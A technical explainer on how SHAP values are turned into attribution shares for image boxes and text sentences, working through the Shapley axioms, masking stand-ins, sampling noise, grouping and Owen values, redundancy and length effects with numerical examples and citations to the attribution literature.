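# SHAP attribution shares for image regions and text sentences

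## How SHAP values become a share of the input

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number, positive or negative, for how much it contributed to that output. The parts are pixels or patches in an image and tokens in a text. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. Its central formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a team's winnings among the players.

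Users usually want to know about objects or sentences rather than single pixels, such as whether a classifier that outputs "vehicle" responded to the vehicle or to the road under it, or whether a question-answering model drew its answer from the first sentence or the third. The attribution share is one attempt to answer such questions. The analyst draws a box around the vehicle, adds up the absolute SHAP values inside it, and divides by the same sum for the whole image to get a percentage. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza et al., 2023) applies this to boxes and sentences, while *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) applies it to a whole caption against a whole image. The percentage depends on many choices, some of which can move it by ten or twenty points.

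### The Shapley value

Call the parts of the input units, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ of them. For any subset $S$, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the units in $S$ are present and a stand-in, such as a blurred patch, replaces each of the others. The SHAP value of unit $i$ is an estimate of its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

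The difference on the right is the change in the output when unit $i$ joins a set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if the units arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that a unit makes over all possible arrival orders.

Take an image with three units, a car, a road and a tree, and a classifier whose output is a score for "vehicle":

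| Units present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| car | 3 |
| road | 1 |
| tree | −1 |
| car, road | 5 |
| car, tree | 2 |
| road, tree | 0 |
| all three | 4 |

The car, road and tree can be added in six orders. The car comes first in two of them and adds 3 each time. It adds 3 when only the tree comes before it (from −1 to 2) and 4 when only the road does. In the other two orders it comes last and adds 4 each time. Its average contribution is 21/6, or 3.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for the road and −1 for the tree.

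The three values sum to 4, the output for the full image minus the output with everything masked. The efficiency axiom requires this equality for every game. The values also satisfy three other axioms. Symmetry gives equal values to two units that make the same difference to every subset. The null-player axiom gives zero to a unit that never changes the output. Linearity requires that when two games are added, their values add too.

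No other rule satisfies all four axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the reason. Any game is a weighted sum of elementary games, each of which has value 1 when every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. In each elementary game, symmetry and efficiency require an equal split within the group, and the null-player axiom gives nothing to units outside it. By linearity, a unit's share in the full game is the weighted sum of its shares in the elementary games. The vehicle game breaks down into 3 for the car alone, 1 for the road alone, −1 for the tree alone, and 1 extra for having car and road together. The car gets its own 3 plus half of the extra point, for a total of 3.5.

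### Masking and estimation

The uniqueness result takes $v$ as given, and no axiom determines what "absent" means for a patch of an image. A network with a fixed input size needs some value in every position. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the average output over inputs that match the present units. This average is hard to compute for images and text, so they also describe two simplifications. The analyst can draw the missing units independently of the present ones or replace them with a single average value.

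In practice, analysts often use cruder stand-ins. Parcalabescu and Frank replace text tokens with the model's mask token and set the pixels of an absent patch to zero, which usually means black. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses the token for an unknown word. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero stand-in almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. One problem with black is that masking a pixel that is already black cannot change the output, so the pixel's SHAP value is zero. Black tyres and paintwork therefore add nothing to the vehicle's total, however much the classifier depends on them.

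The stand-in can matter more than that. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). If both stand-ins are 0, the output is 0 unless both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the stand-in for the first feature is 1 instead, masking that feature changes nothing, and the values become 0 and 1. The first feature's share falls from 50% to 0%, even though the model and input are the same.

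Computing SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ input units, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 units. Parcalabescu and Frank typically have around 40 units per image and caption, or about a trillion subsets, so they sample $2n+1$ of them, roughly 80.

Sampling comes in several forms. The plainest draws random orders and averages the changes that each unit makes. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, treats the problem as a regression. It masks random subsets, records the outputs, and fits a formula with a constant and one coefficient per unit. The fit gives a subset of size $k$ the weight

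$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This weight is largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full, where the effect of a single unit is easiest to isolate. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the coefficients to satisfy efficiency exactly. The coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit uses all subsets and approximate them when it uses a sample.

For single pixels, even this takes a lot of computation, since a 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 of them. GradientSHAP uses gradients instead of masking subsets. It picks a reference image from the data and a random point on the straight line between that reference and the input. It then computes the gradient at that point (the rate at which the output responds to each pixel), multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, and averages the results over many such draws.

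Sampling error can distort shares because they are computed from absolute values. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a small number of subsets is enough for scores over a whole dataset, because the fluctuations average out. That seems right for signed values. But if a unit with a true value of zero gets an estimate of 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in the next, both count as 0.1 after the analyst takes absolute values. Using more subsets per image reduces this surplus, but averaging over more images does not remove it.

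### From values to a share

The attribution mass of a region $R$ is the sum of the absolute SHAP values in it, and its attribution share is that mass over the mass of the whole input:

$$s(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in N}|\phi_i|}$$

In the three-unit image the total mass is 3.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 6, so the car has 58%, the road 25% and the tree 17%. Parcalabescu and Frank take magnitudes because they want to know whether a token is active, whichever way it pushes the output.

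A more realistic image might have a grid of 16 patches, four of them inside a box around the vehicle. If those four have the values 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, their mass is 2.8. If the positive values among the other twelve sum to 2.0 and the negative ones to −2.2, their mass is 4.2. The vehicle's share is then 2.8/7.0, or 40%.

The signed version omits the absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator. The box then sums to 2.2 and the whole image to 2.0, so the vehicle's share is 110% and the background's is −10%. These figures are odd to read as parts of a whole, and they can become much more extreme when the denominator is close to zero. By SHAP's efficiency property, the signed total equals the classifier's score for the real image minus its score for the fully masked one, so it is close to zero whenever the two scores are similar. If the box's values stay the same but the background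 sums to −2.1 instead of −0.2, the total falls to 0.1 and the box's signed share is 2,200%. If the background sums to −2.3, the share is −2,200%. The box's absolute share is 40% in all three cases if the background's absolute values still sum to 4.2.

The absolute total is zero only if every value is zero, which explains much of its appeal. But the share no longer shows whether the region raised or lowered the output, and the denominator no longer corresponds to any difference in the model's output (the next section covers how cancellation affects the comparison). Published formulas do not always make clear which version the paper uses. Cinà and colleagues write that they add up absolute values in a box, but their printed formula has no absolute-value bars, so code that follows it computes the signed share. For sentences, they describe only a normalised sum.

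Text works the same way, with sentences in place of boxes. A question-answering model of the kind that Cinà and colleagues use has two outputs to explain: a probability that the answer starts at a given token, and a probability that it ends at a given token. Each has its own set of SHAP values. With invented masses for a three-sentence passage:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
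| Mass for the answer's start | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share for the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Mass for the answer's end | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Share for the end | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Average of the two shares | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Share of the pooled mass | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Cinà and colleagues average the shares, which gives the start and end outputs equal weight. Pooling the masses gives more weight to whichever output has the larger values. Cinà and colleagues also computed the larger of the two shares for each sentence. In this example, that would give 60%, 60% and 20%, which sum to 140% instead of 100%.

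### Choices the formula leaves open

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that report attributions. The first items to report are the exact output being explained, how a unit is defined, any use of absolute values or normalisation, the stand-in, and what absence means. Each of these affects the shares numerically.

Most classifiers compute a raw score, the logit, and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose two regions add 6 and 3 to a logit that starts at 0. On the logit scale, their shares are 67% and 33%. On the probability scale, either region alone moves the output most of the way from 0.5 to 1, so the other then adds little, and the shares are 54.5% and 45.5%. Parcalabescu and Frank explain the probability that an image and caption match for two of their model families. For CLIP, which encodes image and text separately, they explain a similarity score that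 is not a probability. Comparisons between CLIP and the other models therefore mix two scales. The choice of class also affects the shares. Zafar and colleagues explain the score of the class that the model predicts. When the prediction is wrong, the score of the correct class can have quite different SHAP values.

A box rarely follows the edges of the patches, so the share also depends on how the analyst counts patches that lie partly inside it. If one background patch in the 16-patch example has an absolute value of 0.8 and lies half inside the box, the vehicle's share is 40% when the analyst counts only patches wholly inside, 46% when the analyst splits its value by area, and 51% when the analyst counts every patch that touches the box. Pixel-level values mostly avoid this problem, but a colour pixel has three channels and often three SHAP values, which the analyst must combine. A pixel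 with 0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.1 for blue has a mass of 0 if the analyst sums the channels before taking the absolute value, and 0.6 if the analyst takes the absolute values first.

Boxes also overlap. A rider and a motorcycle occupy much of the same rectangle, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. To measure the share of all annotated objects together, the analyst should merge the boxes and count each pixel once. Outlines work better than boxes for comparing the rider with the motorcycle, because it isn't obvious which object the overlapping area belongs to.

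For text, Cinà and colleagues use the language-processing library spaCy to assign each token to a sentence. Some tokens belong to no sentence, such as the markers that many language models insert at the start of the input and between two segments. Parcalabescu and Frank always give these markers a value of zero because, they argue, the markers collect information from both text and image and so belong to neither.

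In a question-answering task, counting the question's tokens can change the shares more. If they had as much mass as the whole passage in the example above, including them in the total would cut the first sentence's share from 40% to 20%. Cinà and colleagues leave the question out because they expected it to matter for both of the models they compared, and they report similar results with it included. Leaving the question's mass out of the total is different from never masking the question. If the question is never masked, the model always receives it, and the passage tokens' SHAP values change.

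An analyst could skip the token values and mask each sentence as a single unit, which Zafar and colleagues call the direct method. This gives a different quantity, the grouped Shapley value. The next section compares the two.

### Three readings of the same percentage

"The vehicle has 70% of the attribution" can pass for at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim closest to the calculation is that, for this image, the output responded more to masking units in the box than to masking units elsewhere. The share averages over many partial images, so it does not predict the effect of masking only the box. In the three-unit example, the car has a share of 58%, but masking only the car takes the output from 4 to 0. The road has a share of 25%, but masking only the road halves the output, from 4 to 2. The claim also assumes that the SHAP values are faithful, meaning that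 they reflect what the model computes. Cinà and colleagues state that their whole procedure depends on this assumption. A large share inside a box that a person drew is not evidence of faithfulness, because agreement with human expectations is a separate property, which Sarpong and Commey call plausibility.

A claim about the model's general behavior needs many images, and the average alone may mislead. A mean share of 50% could come from a classifier with about 50% on the vehicle in every image, or from one with 90% in half of the images and 10% in the rest. Only the first behaves consistently. Parcalabescu and Frank justify averaging shares over a dataset by the additivity of Shapley values, but that axiom applies to the signed values, not to a ratio of sums of absolute values. The average is still a legitimate descriptive statistic, but the theory gives it no special justification.

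People also read a share as a measure of how informative the region is about the correct label, which is the least secure of the three readings. Vehicles tend to stand on roads, so road pixels help to predict "vehicle" even if a given classifier doesn't use them and the road's share is near zero. A network with random weights has learned nothing about vehicles, yet its shares still sum to 100%. Sarpong and Commey find statements in applied papers that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They hold that no standard attribution method supports such statements without strong further assumptions about how the data arose.

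The calculation does not use correct labels unless the analyst uses one to choose the output. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage, since a model may well have used the image and still answered wrongly. A related method, SAGE, does use labels. It replaces the output in the Shapley formula with the model's average loss over a dataset, so that a feature gets credit for making predictions more accurate. SAGE still measures how much a feature helps a particular model, and the same feature might help a better model more.

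## What the mathematics of a share preserves and loses

An attribution share is calculated from Shapley values, which satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity. The analyst takes their absolute values, adds them up and divides by the total, after which some of these properties no longer hold.

### Which axioms still hold

Shares preserve the symmetry and null-player axioms of Shapley values. Two units that make the same difference to every subset add the same amount to the mass of their regions, and a region whose units never change the output has a share of zero. The shares of regions that cover the image without overlapping sum to 100%, and enlarging a box never lowers its share.

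Shares do not preserve efficiency. Suppose a model is additive, so each patch adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other patches. Region A has two patches with values +3 and −3, and region B has one patch with value +1. Unmasking the whole image raises the output by 1, but the total mass is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so A's share is 6/7, or 86%. But masking all of A doesn't change the output, so A's grouped Shapley value is 0. In general, a region's mass is at least the absolute value of its signed sum, and the two are equal only when the region has no values of opposite sign. A region can therefore have a large share even if it contributes little or nothing to the change in output.

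Shares are not linear either. Suppose A and B have SHAP values of +3 and +1 in one model, and −3 and +1 in another. A's share is 75% in both. In an ensemble that averages the two models' outputs, A's value is 0 and B's is +1, so A's share is 0%.

### The case for absolute values

In the +3 and −3 example, a signed sum assigns 0% to A and 100% to B. But masking either of A's patches moves the output by 3, three times the effect of masking B. The model clearly responds to what is in A, and only the absolute share shows this. Something similar could happen in a photograph of a dog, where the muzzle raises the score for "wolf" and the collar lowers it. The absolute share is better for checking whether the model responds to the contents of the box, while the signed sum is better for checking whether the box as a whole raised the score.

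In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) took absolute values for two gradient-based methods because this improved the scores. They kept the signs of their Shapley values, partly because they also wanted to explain a classifier of facial attributes, where some regions count for "brown hair" and others against it. They considered an evaluation score called relevance mass, which is closely related to the attribution share, but dropped it because it relies on non-negative values. An analyst who wants both kinds of information can report the positive and negative masses separately, which gives 3 and 3 for A, and 1 and 0 for B.

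Taking absolute values cannot undo cancellation within the Shapley average. Suppose unit 1 alone gives an output of 1, unit 2 alone gives 2, and both together give 1. Unit 1 adds 1 when it arrives first and subtracts 1 when it arrives second. Its Shapley value and share are therefore both 0, even though it changes the output in either order. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of 0. A share of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a region.

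### Adding up units or grouping them

Suppose a model outputs 1 when all ten units of an image are present and 0 otherwise, and that region A contains one unit and region B nine. When units are added one at a time, the last one gets all the credit. Each unit comes last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each has a value of 1/10 and A's share is 10%. If A and B are instead treated as single units, A comes last in half of the orders and its value is 1/2. Both numbers are correct Shapley values, the first for a game with ten players and the second for a game with two. No value is negative, so the difference does not come from taking absolute values.

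Less artificial models behave the same way. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Averaging over any missing feature makes the product zero, so the output is non-zero only when every feature is present. Each feature then gets $f(x)/d$, even if one is far larger than the rest, so a region's share is the fraction of the features it contains.

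Every game is made up of elementary games, which give a general rule for when summing and grouping agree. If an elementary game requires $k$ units spread over $g$ regions, and $a \ge 1$ of them are in region A, then summing unit values gives A the fraction $a/k$ of the game's weight, while grouping gives it $1/g$. The two agree when all the required units are in A. They also agree when the game requires only two units, because if the units are in different regions, A gets one half either way. They can differ once a game requires three units. If one is in A and two are in B, A gets 1/3 by summing and 1/2 by grouping.

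Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, reach the same result by subtracting one formula from the other. Individual effects, interactions within a region and two-way interactions between regions cancel, leaving only higher-order interactions across regions. They suggest using the difference to measure how much of this higher-order interaction a model has learned.

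A three-player game from *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) shows how much merging players can change a share. Player 2 alone produces 2, and players 1 and 3 alone produce nothing. Players 1 and 2 together produce 5, players 1 and 3 produce 6, players 2 and 3 produce 7, and all three produce 10. The Shapley values are 2.5, 4 and 3.5, so player 1's share is 25%. If players 2 and 3 become one region, player 1 adds 0 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, for an average of 1.5 and a share of 15%. The drop comes from the game's three-way interaction of −6, because player 1 receives a third of it when the players are separate and half when players 2 and 3 are merged. The game's three two-way interactions don't affect the comparison.

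Additive models avoid the problem as long as the analyst sums signed values. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that summed and grouped values are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. They need independence because their method fills in missing features with values predicted from the present ones. If a fixed value such as a grey patch replaces the missing features, additivity is enough. A sum of absolute values can differ from the grouped value even when both conditions hold. For example, the model with the +3 and −3 patches is additive, but A has a share of 86% and a grouped value of 0.

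Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap in simulations, with ten features in three or five groups. For linear models with independent features, summing and grouping gave the same results, even with added products of features from different groups, as the rule for pairs predicts. The gap grew with the correlation between features. A model with non-linear pairwise terms across groups showed a large gap even when the features were independent. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because each term involves only two features and such terms cannot create a gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error in terms such as $ab^2$ may be the cause.

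They see no reason to prefer the sum of the features' individual Shapley values, which generally isn't a Shapley value of the group and takes longer to compute. With 50 features in five groups, grouping reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. An analyst who divides an image into two regions, a vehicle and its background, needs only four model evaluations.

Grouping also involves an arbitrary choice, because A's value depends on how the analyst divides everything else. In the ten-unit model, A's value is 1/2 if the background is one region, 1/3 if it is two, and 1/10 if it is nine.

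The Owen value gives each unit its own value while taking the groups into account. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the calculation as the same as for the Shapley value, except that it counts only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. The members' values then add up to the group's Shapley value, which *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves for a wider family of such methods. In the ten-unit model, A's unit gets 1/2 and each of B's nine units gets 1/18, so A's share is 50%. In the additive example, the Owen values are again +3, −3 and +1, with an absolute share of 86%.

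### How the partition of an image enters

Owen values matter in practice because the Partition Explainer in the SHAP software computes them for images. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves in half, and so on. For a pixel $i$ in a region $T$ with halves $T_1$ and $T_2$, where $i$ is in $T_1$ and the set $Q$ is already present, Rashid and colleagues give the value as

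$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

The pixel's value is thus the average of two cases, with the other half present and with it absent. If the algorithm has not divided $T$, each pixel in $T$ gets an equal part of $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$. Each split requires two model evaluations, and the algorithm keeps splitting the region with the largest sum of values until it reaches its evaluation limit.

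If the algorithm stops at a rectangle of 100 pixels with a value of 1, and 60 of the pixels belong to the vehicle, the background gets 0.4 even if masking its 40 pixels alone would change nothing. The budget can also change a share greatly. If the first cut separates A from B in the additive example, A has a value of 0 and B a value of 1, so A's share is 0%. A is a low priority for splitting because its sum is zero, but with a larger budget the algorithm may still split it, and its share then rises to 86%. This can happen because splitting an undivided region never changes its signed sum but can increase its mass.

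ShapBPT replaces the rectangles with regions that follow the image's content. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably have similar Shapley values, so dividing a region's value equally among them should introduce less error. Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, on tasks that included image classification, object detection and anomaly detection. ShapBPT's maps matched the object outlines better and scored better on tests that add or remove the highest-valued pixels and track the model's output.

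For one image classifier, a Swin vision transformer, every method except ShapBPT attributed a lot of importance to the background. An analyst could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network and images depending on whether the background shares were computed from ShapBPT's maps or another method's.

The outline scores give ShapBPT some built-in advantage, because it draws its regions along colour edges before it runs the classifier. One experiment avoids uncertainty about what the model uses by testing an artificial model that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are present, so the object's exact share is 100% and any background share comes from the approximation. Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT's advantage was consistent across models and datasets. In their study, 20 participants ranked ShapBPT's map the most helpful of four in 51% of cases, against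 6% for SHAP's rectangles, but such preferences are not evidence about what the model computed.

Finer regions are not always better either. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that fine regions can split evidence that works only in combination, while coarse ones can merge parts of an object with the background. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes forming groups based on interactions in the model. If no interaction crosses a group's boundary, its members' signed values add up to the signed value of the group as a whole, but none of the resulting groups is guaranteed to be "the vehicle".

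### Redundant regions

Suppose the output is 1 if region A or region B is present, as when two sentences of a passage state the same date and either is enough for the answer. Whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each has a value of 1/2. Removing either one changes nothing. Two other models give the same shares:

| Model, with one unit per region | A's share | Output after masking only A |
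|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 50% | 1 |
| Each region adds 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both regions are necessary | 50% | 0 |

All three output 1 for the full input. An analyst cannot tell from the 50% alone whether removing A would leave the answer unchanged or eliminate it.

The number of copies also affects the result. Kumar and colleagues analyse what happens when a dataset with features A and B gains a third feature C that always equals B. They use a method that infers missing features from present ones, so B and C carry the same information. Without C, A's value is the plain average of its contributions before and after B. With C, A's contribution before both B and C gets a weight of 1/3, and its contribution after either gets 2/3. If either A or B is enough for the answer, A's value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If both are necessary, it rises to 2/3. In an additive model, A contributes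 the same amount in both positions, so the copy doesn't change its value.

Asymmetric Shapley values, one proposed repair, drop the symmetry axiom and count only orders in which causes come before their effects. If C is known to be an effect of B, C gets zero and the values of A and B stay as they were. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend on how much the analyst knows about the causal structure. For two sentences with the same date, it isn't clear which one is the cause.

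When features are redundant, a model can also rely on a group that could be left out of training with almost no effect on its error. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features, in which group 2 was a nearly exact copy of group 1 and group 3 was almost unrelated to them. They trained a support vector machine, a standard prediction method, and calculated grouped Shapley values for its prediction error. The groups scored 4.12, 4.01 and 1.54, or 43%, 41% and 16% of the total. Scrambling group 1 without retraining increased the error by 2.64, so the trained model used that group. But retraining without group 1 changed the error by only −0.01, while retraining without group 3 increased it by 1.01.

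Separately trained models can also rely on different copies of the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being comparably good models that rank the features differently. If one model uses the date in the first sentence and another uses the date in the third, faithful rankings for the two models must differ.

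### Loss of scale

Dividing by the total removes the size of the effect. If regions A and B add 6 and 4 to a logit in one image and 0.06 and 0.04 in another, A's share is 60% in both, though nothing in the second image changes the output much. A mean share over a dataset gives the two images equal weight. When the total is very small, much of it can be estimation noise.

Shares can also mislead when comparing models. Suppose the model is additive, all values are positive, and retraining increases the vehicle's mass from 3 to 9 and the road's from 2 to 4. Masking the road now changes the output by twice as much, but the road's share falls from 40% to 31%, which could be mistaken for less reliance on a shortcut. Reporting the total mass and the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs alongside the share would reveal this.

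### How masking can create or remove a share

Changing the stand-in can move a share from 50% to 0%, as in the product example in the previous section. Kumar and colleagues identify a deeper disagreement about what a missing unit should mean. Conditional methods infer missing units from the present ones, while interventional methods fill them in without regard to what is present.

Consider a classifier that outputs 4 if an image contains a car and 0 otherwise, without using the road. Suppose half of all images contain a car, but 90% of images with this kind of road do. Under a conditional method, the expected output is 2 with nothing visible, 3.6 with only the road visible, and 4 once the car is visible. The car's SHAP value is 1.2 and the road's is 0.8, so the road's share is 40%. Under an interventional method, the road's share is 0%.

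Researchers disagree about which answer is better. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and co-authors, who want such indirect influence to show up because it can expose a proxy for a protected attribute, as with postcodes in redlining. They also cite Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit an input that the function ignores. The interventional answer seems right for the question of whether the classifier uses the road pixels. However, it requires running the model on combinations that never occur in real data, where its outputs may have little to do with what it learned. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and co-authors exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations looked fair.

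### Broader objections to Shapley-based importance

Some critics define importance differently. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. It proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

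Even a two-feature function can give an irrelevant feature a substantial share. Suppose the output is 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and the input is (1, 0). Knowing that $x_1=1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant under this definition. If each missing feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8, which gives $x_2$ a share of 25%. Its value is nonzero because, while $x_1$ is hidden, learning that $x_2=0$ lowers the chance of an output of 1 from 75% to 50%. The objection is decisive for an analyst who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction, but much less so for one who wants an average over partial inputs.

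Other critics ask whether the values predict how the output will respond to a change in the input. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with $x$ normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so an input of $x=1$, with an output of 2, has a SHAP value of +2. The function peaks at $x=1$, so a higher $x$ would lower the output, although the positive value might suggest the opposite.

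Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers every method that is complete (their term for efficient) and linear, including SHAP. An analyst sees only the attributions and has to decide between two local behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. The theorem says that

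$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours. Random guessing already achieves equality.

The proof constructs models that combine any chosen behaviour near the input with any chosen attribution value. It does this by adjusting a sufficiently flexible model's output further away, where the reference inputs lie, until the attribution reaches the chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore receive identical attributions, and an analyst who sees only the attributions cannot tell them apart. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this construction, but linear models are not. Converting the attributions into shares does not remove the problem, because the theorem applies to any decision rule that uses only the attributions.

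This is a worst-case result, and SHAP might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks per dataset and tested SHAP on 20 examples for each. It performed close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the response and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. On images, every method they tried, including plain gradients, did about as badly. However, the image tests changed single pixels by a small amount, so they provide little evidence about regions as large as a vehicle.

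The theorem has a similar limit for shares. It requires reference inputs outside the neighbourhood of the change, so it applies to whether darkening a vehicle slightly would alter the score, but does not directly address replacing the entire vehicle with the stand-in. The table of three models already shows that a share cannot settle the effect of replacement, since the same 50% share is compatible with no loss of output and with a total loss. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that test it, which they say can outperform more complex attribution methods.

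## Why region size and text length change the share

An attribution share adds up values over units, so a region with more units tends to have a larger share. This makes it hard to compare shares between regions of different sizes, or for the same sentence in a short passage and a long one. Estimation error adds to the problem by giving attribution to units that should have none. Several corrections exist, but they can rank the same regions in opposite orders.

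### The uniform share

If every unit has the same absolute SHAP value, a region's share is simply the fraction of the units that it contains:

$$a(R)=\frac{|R|}{|N|}$$

A region's uniform share is the share it would have if absolute SHAP values were spread evenly across the input. It is 50% for a box that covers half of an image and 20% for one of five equally long sentences. If a vehicle's box covers 70% of a photograph but has a share of 60%, its share is below uniform, and pixels inside the box have a smaller absolute SHAP value on average than pixels outside it.

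Sentences usually differ in length. In a passage of 100 tokens with sentences of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 tokens, the longest sentence has a uniform share of 40% and the others have 15% each.

A region's fraction of the units equals its fraction of the image area when the units are pixels or equal patches, but not when they are segments of unequal size. Suppose an image has 50 segments, and five of them make up a plain sky that covers half the image. The sky's uniform share is then 10% by segment count and 50% by area. Neither baseline is obviously right, since masking a large segment hides more of the picture but not necessarily more of the evidence. The analyst should at least report which baseline the comparison uses.

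### Dilution in longer texts

Suppose a ten-token sentence has a mass of 0.3, and every other token in the passage has an absolute SHAP value of 0.002. If there are 40 other tokens, their mass is 0.08 and the sentence's share is 0.3/0.38, or 79%. If there are 390, their mass is 0.78 and the share is 28%, even though the sentence's own values are the same. The share is below 50% when there are more than 150 other tokens.

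The 28% correctly describes where the mass lies in the long passage, but the fact that it is lower than the 79% does not show that the model relies less on the sentence. If a study finds lower shares in long articles than in short reviews, the difference in length may be the only reason. Similarly, cropping an image tightly around a vehicle removes background pixels and their mass, which can raise the vehicle's share.

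The example keeps the sentence's mass fixed to isolate the arithmetic. In a real model, extra text changes the partial inputs that the Shapley value averages over, so the sentence's values would probably change too.

### The noise floor

Taking absolute values turns estimation error into positive mass, as in the earlier example of a unit whose estimate alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. If the error $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected absolute value is

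$$E|\varepsilon|=2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Noise adds mass mainly to units with little or no effect. A unit with no effect gets a mass of about $0.8\sigma$ on average. The surplus is much smaller for a unit with a large true value, because the error rarely changes the sign of its estimate. It is about $0.17\sigma$ for a true value of $\sigma$ and only about $0.02\sigma$ for a true value of $2\sigma$.

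Consider an image of 10,000 pixels, of which 200 belong to an object and have a true SHAP value of 0.005 each. The other pixels have a true value of zero, and $\sigma$ is 0.001.

| | Pixels | True mass | Expected measured mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 0 | 7.8 |

The object's true share is 100%, but its measured share is 1.0/8.8, or about 11%, even though each object pixel is five standard deviations from zero and would stand out clearly in a heatmap. Noise pulls every share towards the uniform share, which is 2% for this object, so large empty regions gain the most. For example, if the object lies in the right half of the image, the left half has a true share of 0% and a measured share of about 45%.

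Estimation error could also explain the entire drop from 79% to 28% in the text example. Normally distributed error with $\sigma=0.0025$ would produce the example's average absolute value of 0.002 per token.

Taking more samples raises the object's measured share, but slowly. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many would halve $\sigma$ and raise the share from 11% to about 20%. A measured share of 90% would take roughly 5,000 times as many. Another way to raise the share is to repeat the whole calculation and average the signed values over the runs before taking absolute values. With 100 runs, $\sigma$ falls to 0.0001 and the share rises to 56%. Averaging the shares instead does not help, because every run has the same bias.

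Errors are usually assumed to be independent and normal. Independence does not affect the expected mass, but it does affect how much the mass varies between runs. With independent errors, the noise mass outside the object is 7.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so nearly every run gives a share close to 11%. At the other extreme, if all the pixels have the same error, an error of 0.0001 gives a share of 51% and an error of 0.002 gives 7%. SHAP's Partition Explainer probably falls between these extremes, because all the pixels in an undivided rectangle have the same error.

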